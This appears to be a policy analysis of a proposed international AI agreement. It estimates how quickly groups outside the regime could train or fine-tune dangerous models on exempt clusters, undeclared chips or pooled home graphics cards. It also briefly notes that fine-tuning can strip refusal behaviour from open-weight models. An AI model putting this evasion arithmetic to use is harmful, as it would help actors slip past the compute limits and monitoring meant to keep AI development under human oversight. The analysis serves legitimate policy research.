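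Slow connections matter least in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model attempts many problems and a program scores the results. Training then strengthens whatever led to high scores. Most of the work is producing the attempts, which a site can do with a version of the model that is a few training steps out of date. Prime Intellect, a company that organizes distributed training, used more than 800 machines to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines producing attempts used four times as much computing power as those doing the training. The resulting model, INTELLECT-2, does little to show that the method works well. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which it seems to do worse than the model it started from, although they are unsure whether distributed training was the cause.

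### How much compute the splitting wastes

Pooling efficiency depends mostly on how much quality a model loses when more sites share the work. Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes on the same amount of text, using one, two, four and eight copies of the model. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model (35 million parameters) and 1.1 percent higher for a model with 2.4 billion parameters.

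These percentages look small, but loss falls very slowly as compute increases. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.0953. Since they trained larger models on proportionally more text, compute rose with the square of the number of parameters. A higher loss can therefore be converted into wasted compute:

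**extra compute factor = (loss with split training / loss in one place)^(2 / 0.0953)**

The exponent relating loss to compute is about 21. With eight copies of a 550-million-parameter model, the loss was 1.7 percent higher, and making up for that would take 1.017^21, or about 1.4, times the compute. Epoch AI derives a factor of 1.5 for eight sites from the same study, so chips spread across eight sites do about two thirds of the work they would do in one data center.

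Epoch then extrapolates to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of 6, assuming that each eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the compute by 1.5 again. Going from 1 to 10,000 sites takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5^4.4 is roughly 6. Epoch calls this estimate naive, and it extends the data more than a thousandfold.

In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test, using up to 96 copies of a model with 512 million parameters. They compared several optimizers, the rules that turn measured errors into parameter changes. The table converts their losses with the formula above. The conversion is rough because Charles and colleagues fitted the exponent to different data, but the two studies agree well where they overlap. With eight copies and the standard optimizer, AdamW, both found a loss 1.7 percent higher at about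 this model size.

| Sites | Epoch's rule | AdamW | Best optimizer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 96 | 2.4 | 10 | 2.2 |

The AdamW column compares split training with AdamW in one place. The last column compares the lowest loss at each number of sites with the lowest loss any of the optimizers reached in one place.

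With AdamW, Epoch's rule fails well before 100 sites. A run on 32 sites does the useful work of about 11, and tripling the sites to 96 reduces that to 9. With the best optimizers, the rule holds up to 96 sites. Extending the trend in the last column to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 8 to 10, somewhat worse than Epoch's 6.

Part of the problem is the experiment's design. Belilovsky and colleagues kept the total batch at 2 million tokens, so each of the 96 sites saw only about 21,000 tokens per step and calculated its changes from very little text. A larger run would use larger batches. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size for DiLoCo increases with the number of copies, which suggests a big model could make good use of more sites than a small one.

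### Would a large model lose less?

In Charles and colleagues' data, the extra compute needed for eight copies falls from a factor of 2.2 for the smallest model to 1.25 for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Replacing Epoch's 1.5 with 1.25 lowers the extrapolated factor for 10,000 sites from 6 to 2.7. Their fitted curves are even more favorable and imply that the disadvantage of using four copies disappears at around 4 billion parameters.

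The gap didn't disappear when Charles and colleagues trained larger models. With four copies, the loss was 0.18 percent higher than in ordinary training at 4 billion parameters and 0.29 percent higher at 10 billion. These gaps are small, and they tuned the large runs less thoroughly than the small ones. Still, four copies did worse than ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, where the curves predicted they would do better.

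Google's results are more encouraging for distributed training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which eight groups of chips train at their own pace and send pieces of the model to a central coordinator, which doesn't wait for slow groups. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained this way matched ordinarily trained models on standard tests of text and images. The system also worked with two types of Google chip in the same run, although the slowest group was 18 percent slower than the fastest. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, the eight groups kept 88 percent of their computing time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training.

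These are data-center conditions. A home computer may switch off every night, and gaming cards differ in speed by far more than 18 percent. The experiment also used only eight groups, far fewer than 10,000. It is good evidence that a few large sites lose almost nothing by working together, but only weak evidence about thousands of small ones.

### Each site needs room for the model

Memory is a separate limit that a better connection would not remove. In plain data parallelism, every site must hold the complete model. The MIRI draft exempts sites with up to 1,280 GB of memory, which is enough for at most 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter.

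To train a larger model, the sites have to split it among themselves and accept the delays of pipeline parallelism. A group of gaming cards has to do this even for small models, while a group of eight-chip servers has to do it only for models the size of Covenant-72B. For large models, this adds to the handicap of the gaming cards' slower links.

### What people have trained this way

The table lists three public training runs done over the internet and, for comparison, a model that Meta trained in its own data centers. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, two to calculate the output and four to work out the corrections, so the FLOP column is 6 times the product of the two columns before it. The last column gives the scores Lidin and colleagues measured on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four answer choices per question.

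| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind so far. It is the first of the three to produce a competitive model. Consilience scored no better than random guessing, despite using almost five times the compute of INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 with a little over half the compute, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B had better training text, so the comparison doesn't show that distributed training was more efficient.

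INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both ran on data-center chips, so neither shows what home cards can do. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 servers with eight H100s each, and these servers would be exempt under the MIRI draft. Each Covenant-72B participant was asked to supply at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip worth about 2.3 H100e. Eight B200s come to about 18 H100e, so every participant would have owned a cluster covered by the draft.

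Lidin and colleagues report that the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, with an average of 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of work. The figure for the earlier INTELLECT-1 run was about 82 percent. The 94.5 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the same paper, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Each site's changes are about 2 GB after compression. Uploading them at 110 megabits per second would take 143 seconds, and downloading those of 19 other sites at 500 would take 10 minutes. The chips would then spend only about 62 percent of the time computing. The reported times and speeds roughly agree if the speed limits apply to each of a site's eight chips separately.

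Downloads would become a serious obstacle with more sites. If 10,000 participants each had to download everyone's changes, a single exchange would take more than three and a half days at 500 megabits per second. A run of that size would have to combine the changes differently, and no public run has done so.

### Precedents for participation

Epoch AI considers three kinds of evidence for how large a distributed network could become: spare capacity in the world's AI chips, a volunteer science project, and Bitcoin. The first is largely irrelevant under a consolidation regime, because most of the spare capacity would be in monitored facilities. The other two, along with the network behind Covenant-72B, can at least indicate, to an order of magnitude, how many owners would join.

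Folding@home is a project in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move, for medical research. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2020, when many people joined to help with coronavirus research. Kryś and colleagues estimate that 280,000 graphics cards supplied about 94 percent of that speed, or about 8 TFLOP/s per card. If roughly 200 million desktop cards were in use then, as now, about 0.14 percent of them took part. Counting laptops would lower the share below 0.1 percent.

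Folding@home is the best evidence on what unpaid volunteers will do with home computers, but they would probably do less for a prohibited training run. Folding@home was legal, unlike a large pooled run under the MIRI draft, and it had a popular cause when many people were at home.

Folding@home provides almost no evidence about how efficiently computers can be pooled for a single training run, because its computers worked on separate simulations and one that dropped out delayed only its own part. Kryś and colleagues similarly warn against carrying its speed over to AI training because the calculations are so different. Epoch nevertheless multiplies Folding@home's peak speed by 100 days to get a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by 6, Epoch's own factor for 10,000 sites, would leave 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Folding@home had far more than 10,000 sites.

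Bitcoin is a precedent in terms of the money invested in equipment. People earn bitcoins by running machines that perform a certain calculation as often as possible. Epoch estimates the value of these machines by multiplying the network's total speed (943 exahashes per second) by one company's cost of $30 million per exahash per second, which gives roughly $30 billion. Epoch says a company could build an AI data center of about a gigawatt for that sum.

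A reward can evidently bring together an enormous amount of hardware with no central owner. But Bitcoin machines can only do this one calculation, so they can't train a model, and their owners have no other use for them. People also bought most of the network's equipment to earn the reward. Organizers could not expand that way under a consolidation regime that tracks new AI chips from the factory. They would have to attract existing chips that are mostly used for other things.

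Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer comparison for home cards. Until 2022 its participants earned money with ordinary graphics cards. At its peak it used millions of them, which was at least a few percent of all the cards in use and many times the share that Folding@home attracted. Payment therefore seems to matter much more than goodwill. Ethereum's cards also needed to exchange almost no data, so it too is evidence only about how many owners would take part.

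The network behind Covenant-72B, called Templar, is the only one of these precedents that trained a model. It rewards participants through a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and anyone with suitable hardware may join. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 16.9 in each round. Lidin and colleagues had capped each round at 20, so the average partly reflects their choice. But they also had to extend the training schedule because fewer participants contributed than they had planned for, which suggests that there was no surplus of willing participants with eight B200s to spare.

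Epoch gives Templar's speed as 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which appears to be about ten times too high for this run. In each round, 20 sites processed about 236 million tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, a model with 72 billion parameters would need about 10^20 FLOP per round. Each round took 1,270 seconds, so the speed was about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At Epoch's speed the whole run would have taken six days, whereas the number of rounds implies that it took more than two months. Epoch may have counted more of the network than this one run. The lower figure is consistent with Epoch's remark that Folding@home's scale would be about 30 times that of today's largest networks.

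If every site had exactly eight B200s, the run reached about 22 percent of its chips' peak speed, less than half the 50 percent that Scher and colleagues assume for a data center. The whole group came to about 360 H100e, less than a tenth of a percent of the 480,000 H100e that exempt clusters might hold.

### Ranges for the two factors

Pooling efficiency accounts for both the quality lost by splitting the run and the time lost in waiting. For about ten large, well-connected sites, 0.5 to 0.95 fits the experiments. The high end corresponds to Google's results, and the low end to Epoch's factor of 1.5 with a fifth of the time spent on communication. For about 100 sites, the range is 0.1 to 0.6. For 10,000 sites, it is perhaps 0.03 to 0.35, with 0.15 as a middle value, but both ends of this last range are extrapolations.

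The participation share differs even more between kinds of hardware:

| Hardware | Stock (H100e) | Participation share | H100e taking part | Pooling efficiency | Useful H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt accelerator clusters | 480,000 | 1% (0.1–10%) | 4,800 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 1,400 |
| Larger undeclared clusters | about 1 million | 10% (1–50%) | 100,000 | 0.4 (0.1–0.95) | 40,000 |
| Desktop graphics cards | 10 million | 0.1% (0.01–5%) | 10,000 | 0.05 (0.01–0.2) | 500 |

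The last column multiplies the middle values.

For exempt clusters, the low end of the participation share is what Templar achieved. The middle value would require about 300 full clusters of 16 H100e, and the high end would require 3,000, far more than any training precedent supports. For graphics cards, the middle value comes from Folding@home, and the high end would require rewards on the scale of Ethereum's. The pooling efficiency of graphics cards is the least certain number in the table. Epoch's rule gives 0.09 for 200,000 separate cards, and slow home connections and the need to divide the model should lower it further.

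The range for undeclared clusters is a guess, because no precedent applies to them. A single owner can use all of its chips for one run without persuading anyone else, so the participation share depends on how many owners there are and whether they cooperate. The table assumes that each cluster has 1,000 H100e, so the middle value corresponds to 100 sites.

On these figures, the undeclared clusters contribute the most useful computing power, although graphics cards hold about ten times as much in total. The amount is sensitive to the guess about how many undeclared chips take part. If only 1 percent did, in ten clusters, they would contribute about 6,500 useful H100e instead of 40,000. That would still be more than three times the middle values for the other two kinds of hardware combined.

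Multiplying the high ends of both ranges would overstate useful computing power, because pooling efficiency falls as participation rises. By Epoch's rule, ten times as many sites do only 6.4 times as much useful work. A hundredfold increase in the participation of exempt clusters, from 0.1 to 10 percent, would raise their useful computing power about 40-fold, from roughly 250 to 10,000 H100e.

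## How much compute does a dangerous model need?

Published proposals for banning large training runs set the threshold anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. On a fixed set of chips, training time is proportional to the size of the run, so the choice of threshold alone can change the training time by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous capability.

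### Why no agreed figure exists

People mean different things by a "dangerous model". The MIRI draft targets superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. AI companies test their models for more limited abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model could plausibly gain such an ability with a small fraction of the compute a superintelligence would need.

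Even for a single danger, the available forecasting method predicts a model's loss rather than its abilities. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and companies extrapolate it from small experiments to larger models. Knowing that the loss will fall by 2 percent doesn't show whether the model could run a cyberattack. MIRI mentions two ways to connect loss with ability. Researchers can estimate how much text a reader would need to tell the model's writing from a person's, or they can look for a correlation between loss and benchmark scores. The second way also requires a benchmark that resembles real work, and few do.

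These forecasts also assume that training methods and data stay the same. Both are currently improving quickly, so the same amount of compute can train a more capable model each year.

Experts disagree even about how regulators should use such a number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked specialists how far they agreed with 98 statements. They generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about the role of training compute.

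### Bans and reporting duties

Developers who exceed some of the commonly cited compute thresholds only have to file reports or apply for a license. Most of the thresholds don't mark the point where a model becomes too dangerous to exist.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or proposal | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Approval in advance, and monitoring |
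| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| 10^25 | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | Licensing or registration |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban, or closer scrutiny |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Transparency duties |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | Ban |

Neither of the two laws in this table bans a model because of the compute used to train it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and European legislators clearly expect companies to keep building them. The US government used 10^26 FLOP to define "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule it has since withdrawn. According to the Institute for Law & AI, American and European thresholds trigger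 duties such as reporting, and the law should include a way to update the thresholds. Some treaty proposals work similarly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a compute threshold above which developers could still train models but would need audits of their models, security and management.

The 10^25 proposal is harder to classify. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training beyond a critical size. They give 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling, and write that crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap and Barten list the same figure as a strict limit. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the proposal is probably meant as a ban, but the number is taken from the policy debate and has no separate safety argument to support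 it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue for basing the limit on compute because tests for dangerous abilities can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and because a regulator can measure compute before a model exists. They would use broad ability tests to update the limit. If a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute, the regulator would lower the limit, with a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

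### The reasons for 10^27 and for 10^24

In *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre argues for a hard limit that governments can define and verify without much ambiguity. He thinks a cap starting at 10^27 FLOP can probably prevent the most extreme case, a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that this cap might still permit "some powerful and dangerous systems", so his figure doesn't imply that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is safe. He would control those systems through licensing, safety standards and strict legal liability for AI that combines high ability, autonomy and generality.

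*A Narrow Path* proposes the same two thresholds, with licensing at 10^25 FLOP and a ban at 10^27 FLOP. Its lead author, Andrea Miotti, also helped draft *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision is a ban above a set amount of compute.

Aguirre's limit is tighter than it looks because of how he counts compute. Under Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a fine-tuned model's compute includes the training of the original model, so a developer couldn't stay under the cap by splitting a very large run into an original model and a later upgrade. If a smaller model learned from a larger one's answers, the larger model's training counts too.

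The MIRI drafters put the ban a thousand times lower because they want a limit they think is safe without further management. They expect the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time models trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable. They also want a margin for methods that researchers develop illegally afterwards. They compare the lower limit to braking when driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. They describe it as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for a superintelligence, given the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins.

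They cite arms control as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars. The run would take about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s training in FP8 at 50 percent utilization, so the estimate implies a rental price of roughly $3.60 per chip-hour. Money would not be much of an obstacle to a run of this size, so the obstacle would have to be access to chips.

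### Where known models fall

Researchers estimate training compute either from the size of the model and its training data or from how long its chips ran. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 6 operations per active parameter for each token, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues round this to 3 × 10^24.

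Chip time is the better basis for estimating the training compute of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours. At 50 percent utilization, that comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran in FP16 and 7.5 × 10^24 if they ran in FP8. The usual estimate of 5 × 10^24 lies between the two.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
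| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1–2 × 10^25 | 10–20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates, because OpenAI and xAI have not disclosed their totals. *Keep the Future Human* puts GPT-4 at about 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI puts it at about twice that. Epoch AI also made the Grok 4 estimate.

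The table shows how strict the MIRI limit is. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models already exceeded it by mid-2025. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used about half the compute the limit allows.

Large open-weight models released in 2026 did not necessarily take much more compute to train. For example, a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens (illustrative values) would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU's threshold. For many models this calculation isn't possible, because the developer gives the number of parameters but not the amount of training text or the compute spent on later training.

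### What developers have found

The clearest warnings from developers' safety tests concern models whose training compute is undisclosed, so they don't show how much compute a dangerous model needs. MIRI notes that AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic took that position on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so on ChatGPT agent two months later.

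The most informative test of a model with a known size was OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120B. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI concluded that neither reached the "High" level in its safety framework, at which a model could give novices meaningful help creating a known biological threat or remove existing obstacles to large cyberattacks.

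This suggests that about 5 × 10^24 FLOP was not enough to produce those particular dangers with 2025 methods. The evidence is weak because it comes from one model, tested by its own developer, and someone with more time might have gotten further. It also doesn't show what the same amount of compute could produce with later methods, which is what the MIRI drafters worry about most.

### Is 10^24 too low?

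The main objection to MIRI's limit is that companies have trained models with hundreds of times as much compute, and no catastrophe has followed. If runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP have proved survivable, a ban at 10^24 FLOP gives up a great deal for little added safety. Accepting this objection would also allow larger exempt clusters. If the goal is to keep unmonitored groups from reproducing a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for about 50 years, and better methods reduce the compute needed tenfold, an agreement could exempt clusters of 64 H100s instead of 16, assuming FP16 and 50 percent utilization.

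The drafters agree with part of this. They write that today's leading models are not yet dangerous in the sense that matters to them, and their draft lets people keep using every model that exists when the agreement begins. But they disagree with the conclusion because they think leading models may be close to doing AI research on their own, tests of a model's abilities are unreliable, and a tenfold reduction in required compute is too little to assume over 50 years.

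The safety record of closed models is also less reassuring than it looks. Companies run those models on their own computers, where they can refuse requests and block users, and a group that secretly trained a model would have no reason to do either. Open-weight models are better evidence because anyone can remove their safeguards. Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 38 times the compute that MIRI would allow, has been available since 2024 and has caused nothing like the disaster the drafters fear.

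A comment under MIRI's post warned that policymakers may dismiss a ban at 10^24 FLOP as extreme, because the EU and California set their thresholds ten and a hundred times higher. The commenter also suspected that governments had chosen those thresholds for political feasibility rather than from a safety analysis. The MIRI author largely agreed, and hoped the post would also be useful to current regulators. The comparison is a little unfair to the existing laws, because their thresholds trigger paperwork, and the threshold for a ban can reasonably be different.

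Another commenter asked what happens if a dangerous model needs far less compute than even that, such as 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 running at its full FP16 speed could perform that much computation in about 28 hours. No inspection agency could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter argued for a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing it. MIRI admits that even its 16-H100 limit for exempt clusters probably can't be monitored reliably, and it gave ease of monitoring little weight when choosing the limits.

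On the present evidence, 10^24 FLOP is a safety margin rather than an estimate of where danger begins. A larger margin makes sense if violators' methods are likely to improve, and a smaller one if the agreement's research restrictions work. An estimate based on 10^24 FLOP therefore gives the shortest time in which someone could break the draft's ban on new models, which may be much shorter than the time needed to build something catastrophic.

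### Compute is a rough guide to danger

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Better data or a better method can make a small model outperform a larger one. Further training after the main run and extra computation while the model answers can also add abilities that a simple compute total doesn't reflect.

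The public runs over the internet contain an extreme case, since INTELLECT-1 outscored Consilience 40B with about a fifth of the compute.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends a more limited use of compute, as a first filter. Regulators can use it to pick out models of potential concern, then examine those models more closely before deciding what their developers must do. Some errors are tolerable in a first filter, because the developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold only has to do some reporting and testing.

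A ban has no second step to correct its mistakes, so Hooker's criticism applies fully to it. MIRI acknowledges the problem but sees no better option. A regulator can learn what a model can do only after someone has trained it, which may be too late. Compute can be measured in advance, inspectors can verify it from the chips, and it tracks cost. The drafters also expect compute to track ability better under their agreement than it does now, because research restrictions would slow improvements in methods.

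Counting compute exactly is also difficult. The draft counts operations in the format the developer used or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher, so training with FP8's shorter numbers doesn't lower the count. The draft also treats unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what the model could do.

For chips outside the regime, the errors that matter most are dangerous models below the limit. Nobody will be there to examine them.

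### Starting from a model that already exists

All of these limits apply to models trained from scratch, but a group outside the regime could download an existing model. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a group that starts from it needs only the compute for whatever it wants to add.

The MIRI draft therefore has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public, but can prevent large modifications to them. The limit applies only to the compute used in the new training, whereas Aguirre's rule adds that compute to the original model's total.

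Someone who used 10^23 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3 on more ordinary text would gain very little. This would add about 3 percent to the model's original compute and lower its loss by about 0.15 percent, based on the relationship between loss and compute that Charles and colleagues measured.

More specialized training can do much more with the same compute:

- **Fine-tuning** continues training on a small set of chosen examples, to give the model a skill or remove a habit such as refusing harmful requests.
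- **Distillation** is a form of fine-tuning in which a stronger model writes the examples.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains the model on its own scored attempts.

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They found that most improved results on a relevant test more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, typically using less than 1 percent of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, 1 percent is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, well within the draft's limit.

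The table compares four cases from 2025 with the draft's limit.

| Model and method | Extra compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10^23 limit |
|---|---|---|
| s1-32B, distillation | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1's 70B student, distillation | about 2 × 10^21 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mainly reinforcement learning | 1–2 × 10^23 | 100–200% |
| Grok 4, reinforcement learning | about 2.5 × 10^26 | 250,000% |

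s1-32B was made by fine-tuning an open-weight model on 1,000 difficult questions paired with reasoning written by a Google model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft exempts, and made the model much better at competition mathematics. The figure in the table assumes 50 percent utilization in FP16.

DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones using about 800,000 examples. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example, training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is far below even the level at which the draft agreement requires monitoring. Distillation requires access to a stronger model's answers, so it mainly spreads existing abilities and does less to create new ones.

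Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the examples it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3 solved 39 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition for high-school students, and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, solved 80 percent. DeepSeek later reported that building R1 from that base model took 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At 20 to 40 percent utilization in FP16, that is 1 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3 to 6 percent of the original training. The rounded totals for the two models differ by 10^24 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit, but the rounding makes that difference a poor estimate of the compute this step used.

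The compute used for DeepSeek-R1's improvement would therefore be at or slightly above the draft's limit, and modest efficiency gains would bring it below. A violator might not need to exceed the limit to make a similarly substantial improvement.

Leading companies now use much more compute for reinforcement learning than they used to. When xAI presented Grok 4, it indicated that this stage used about as much compute as the original training. Half of Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2,500 times the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP. The limit would rule out anything on that scale, and a group with only a few exempt clusters couldn't attempt it anyway.

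Nobody has shown that further training with a few times 10^23 FLOP can turn a harmless open-weight model into a catastrophic one, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120B is some evidence that it can't. Still, further training of an existing model is the route to a more dangerous model that takes the least compute. The amount needed depends heavily on how good the best public model is when the agreement begins, so every stronger release before then leaves a violator with less training to do.

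### Running models without training them

The remainder can also run existing models, which the MIRI draft allows. How many copies it can run depends mostly on memory. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to fit on a single accelerator with 80 GB. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 670 GB with 8-bit parameters, which is slightly more than a server with eight H100s has but well below the memory of a full exempt cluster of sixteen.

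| Hardware outside the regime | Model | Hardware per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt clusters, 480,000 H100e | gpt-oss-120B | 1 H100 | 480,000 |
| Exempt clusters, 480,000 H100e | DeepSeek-R1 | 16 H100s | 30,000 |
| Larger undeclared clusters, 1 million H100e | DeepSeek-R1 | 16 H100s | about 60,000 |
| 40 million graphics cards with 16 GB or more | gpt-oss-20B | 1 card | up to 40 million |

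The first three rows treat all the accelerators as H100s. The model in the last row, gpt-oss-20B, is a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120B that OpenAI built for computers with 16 GB of memory. The graphics cards would have little memory to spare, and nearly all of them belong to people who use them for something else.

One copy of a model can work on many tasks at once. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, or 7.4 × 10^10 operations for DeepSeek-R1. At 5 percent of its FP16 peak, a cluster of sixteen H100s would produce about 10,700 tokens per second, enough for roughly 200 tasks at 50 tokens per second each. The 5 percent assumption is deliberately low because memory speed often limits this work. At that rate, the exempt clusters together could handle about 6 million tasks at once.

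None of this requires the clusters to work together on a single calculation. Slow connections make the remaining compute less useful for training but hardly affect its ability to run models. Graphics cards also lose much less of their usefulness here than in training, if the model fits in their memory.

An agreement that limits only training therefore works only if no catastrophically dangerous model is publicly available when it starts. Users of such a model could run thousands of copies at once. Scher and colleagues write that governments would then have to control the running of models too, which would take more invasive measures, and they give this as a reason to stop before anyone trains such a model. If a public model could do AI research, people could also use it on exempt chips to look for more efficient training methods, which MIRI expects would make the agreement's research restrictions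 harder to verify.

### Three sizes of training run

For a new model trained from scratch, the most useful targets are 10^24, 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The MIRI draft would ban training at 10^24 FLOP, a little less than DeepSeek-V3 used. 10^25 FLOP is the EU's threshold, the ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, and roughly the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the amount that Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would ban. On the same hardware, training with 10^25 FLOP takes ten times as long as with 10^24, and training with 5 × 10^26 takes five hundred times as long. Further training of an existing model up to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP takes a tenth as long as training a new one with 10^24.

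## How long would the training take on what is left?

One exempt cluster would take about two years to train a model with 10^24 FLOP, the amount at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. A few hundred such clusters could do it in about three weeks if their owners cooperated.

### One cluster at the limit

Scher and colleagues assume that sixteen H100s train in FP8 at 50 percent utilization:

**16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s**

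At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10^24 takes 731 days. The drafters conclude that people could reach the monitoring threshold on undeclared chips, but that reaching the banned size would be "somewhat impractical". They also say that 10^24 FLOP would take 32 years on a single H100, 117 days on 100 of them, and just over a day on 10,000.

Larger training runs would take far too long on one exempt cluster. It would need 20 years for 10^25 FLOP and about 1,000 years for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4. One published calculation gives 1,981 years for the same run. It assumes that each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, which is the FP16 speed, while the drafters use the FP8 speed, which is nearly twice as high. Both estimates far exceed the three to six years that accelerators probably last.

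By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that a leading data center, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, could train models at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. It would finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 19 days.

An exempt set of older chips is much slower than sixteen H100s. The draft's memory limit allows sixteen 80 GB A100s, which have no FP8 mode. At 50 percent utilization, they would take almost 13 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Without the memory limit, an owner could keep fifty A100s and finish in about four years.

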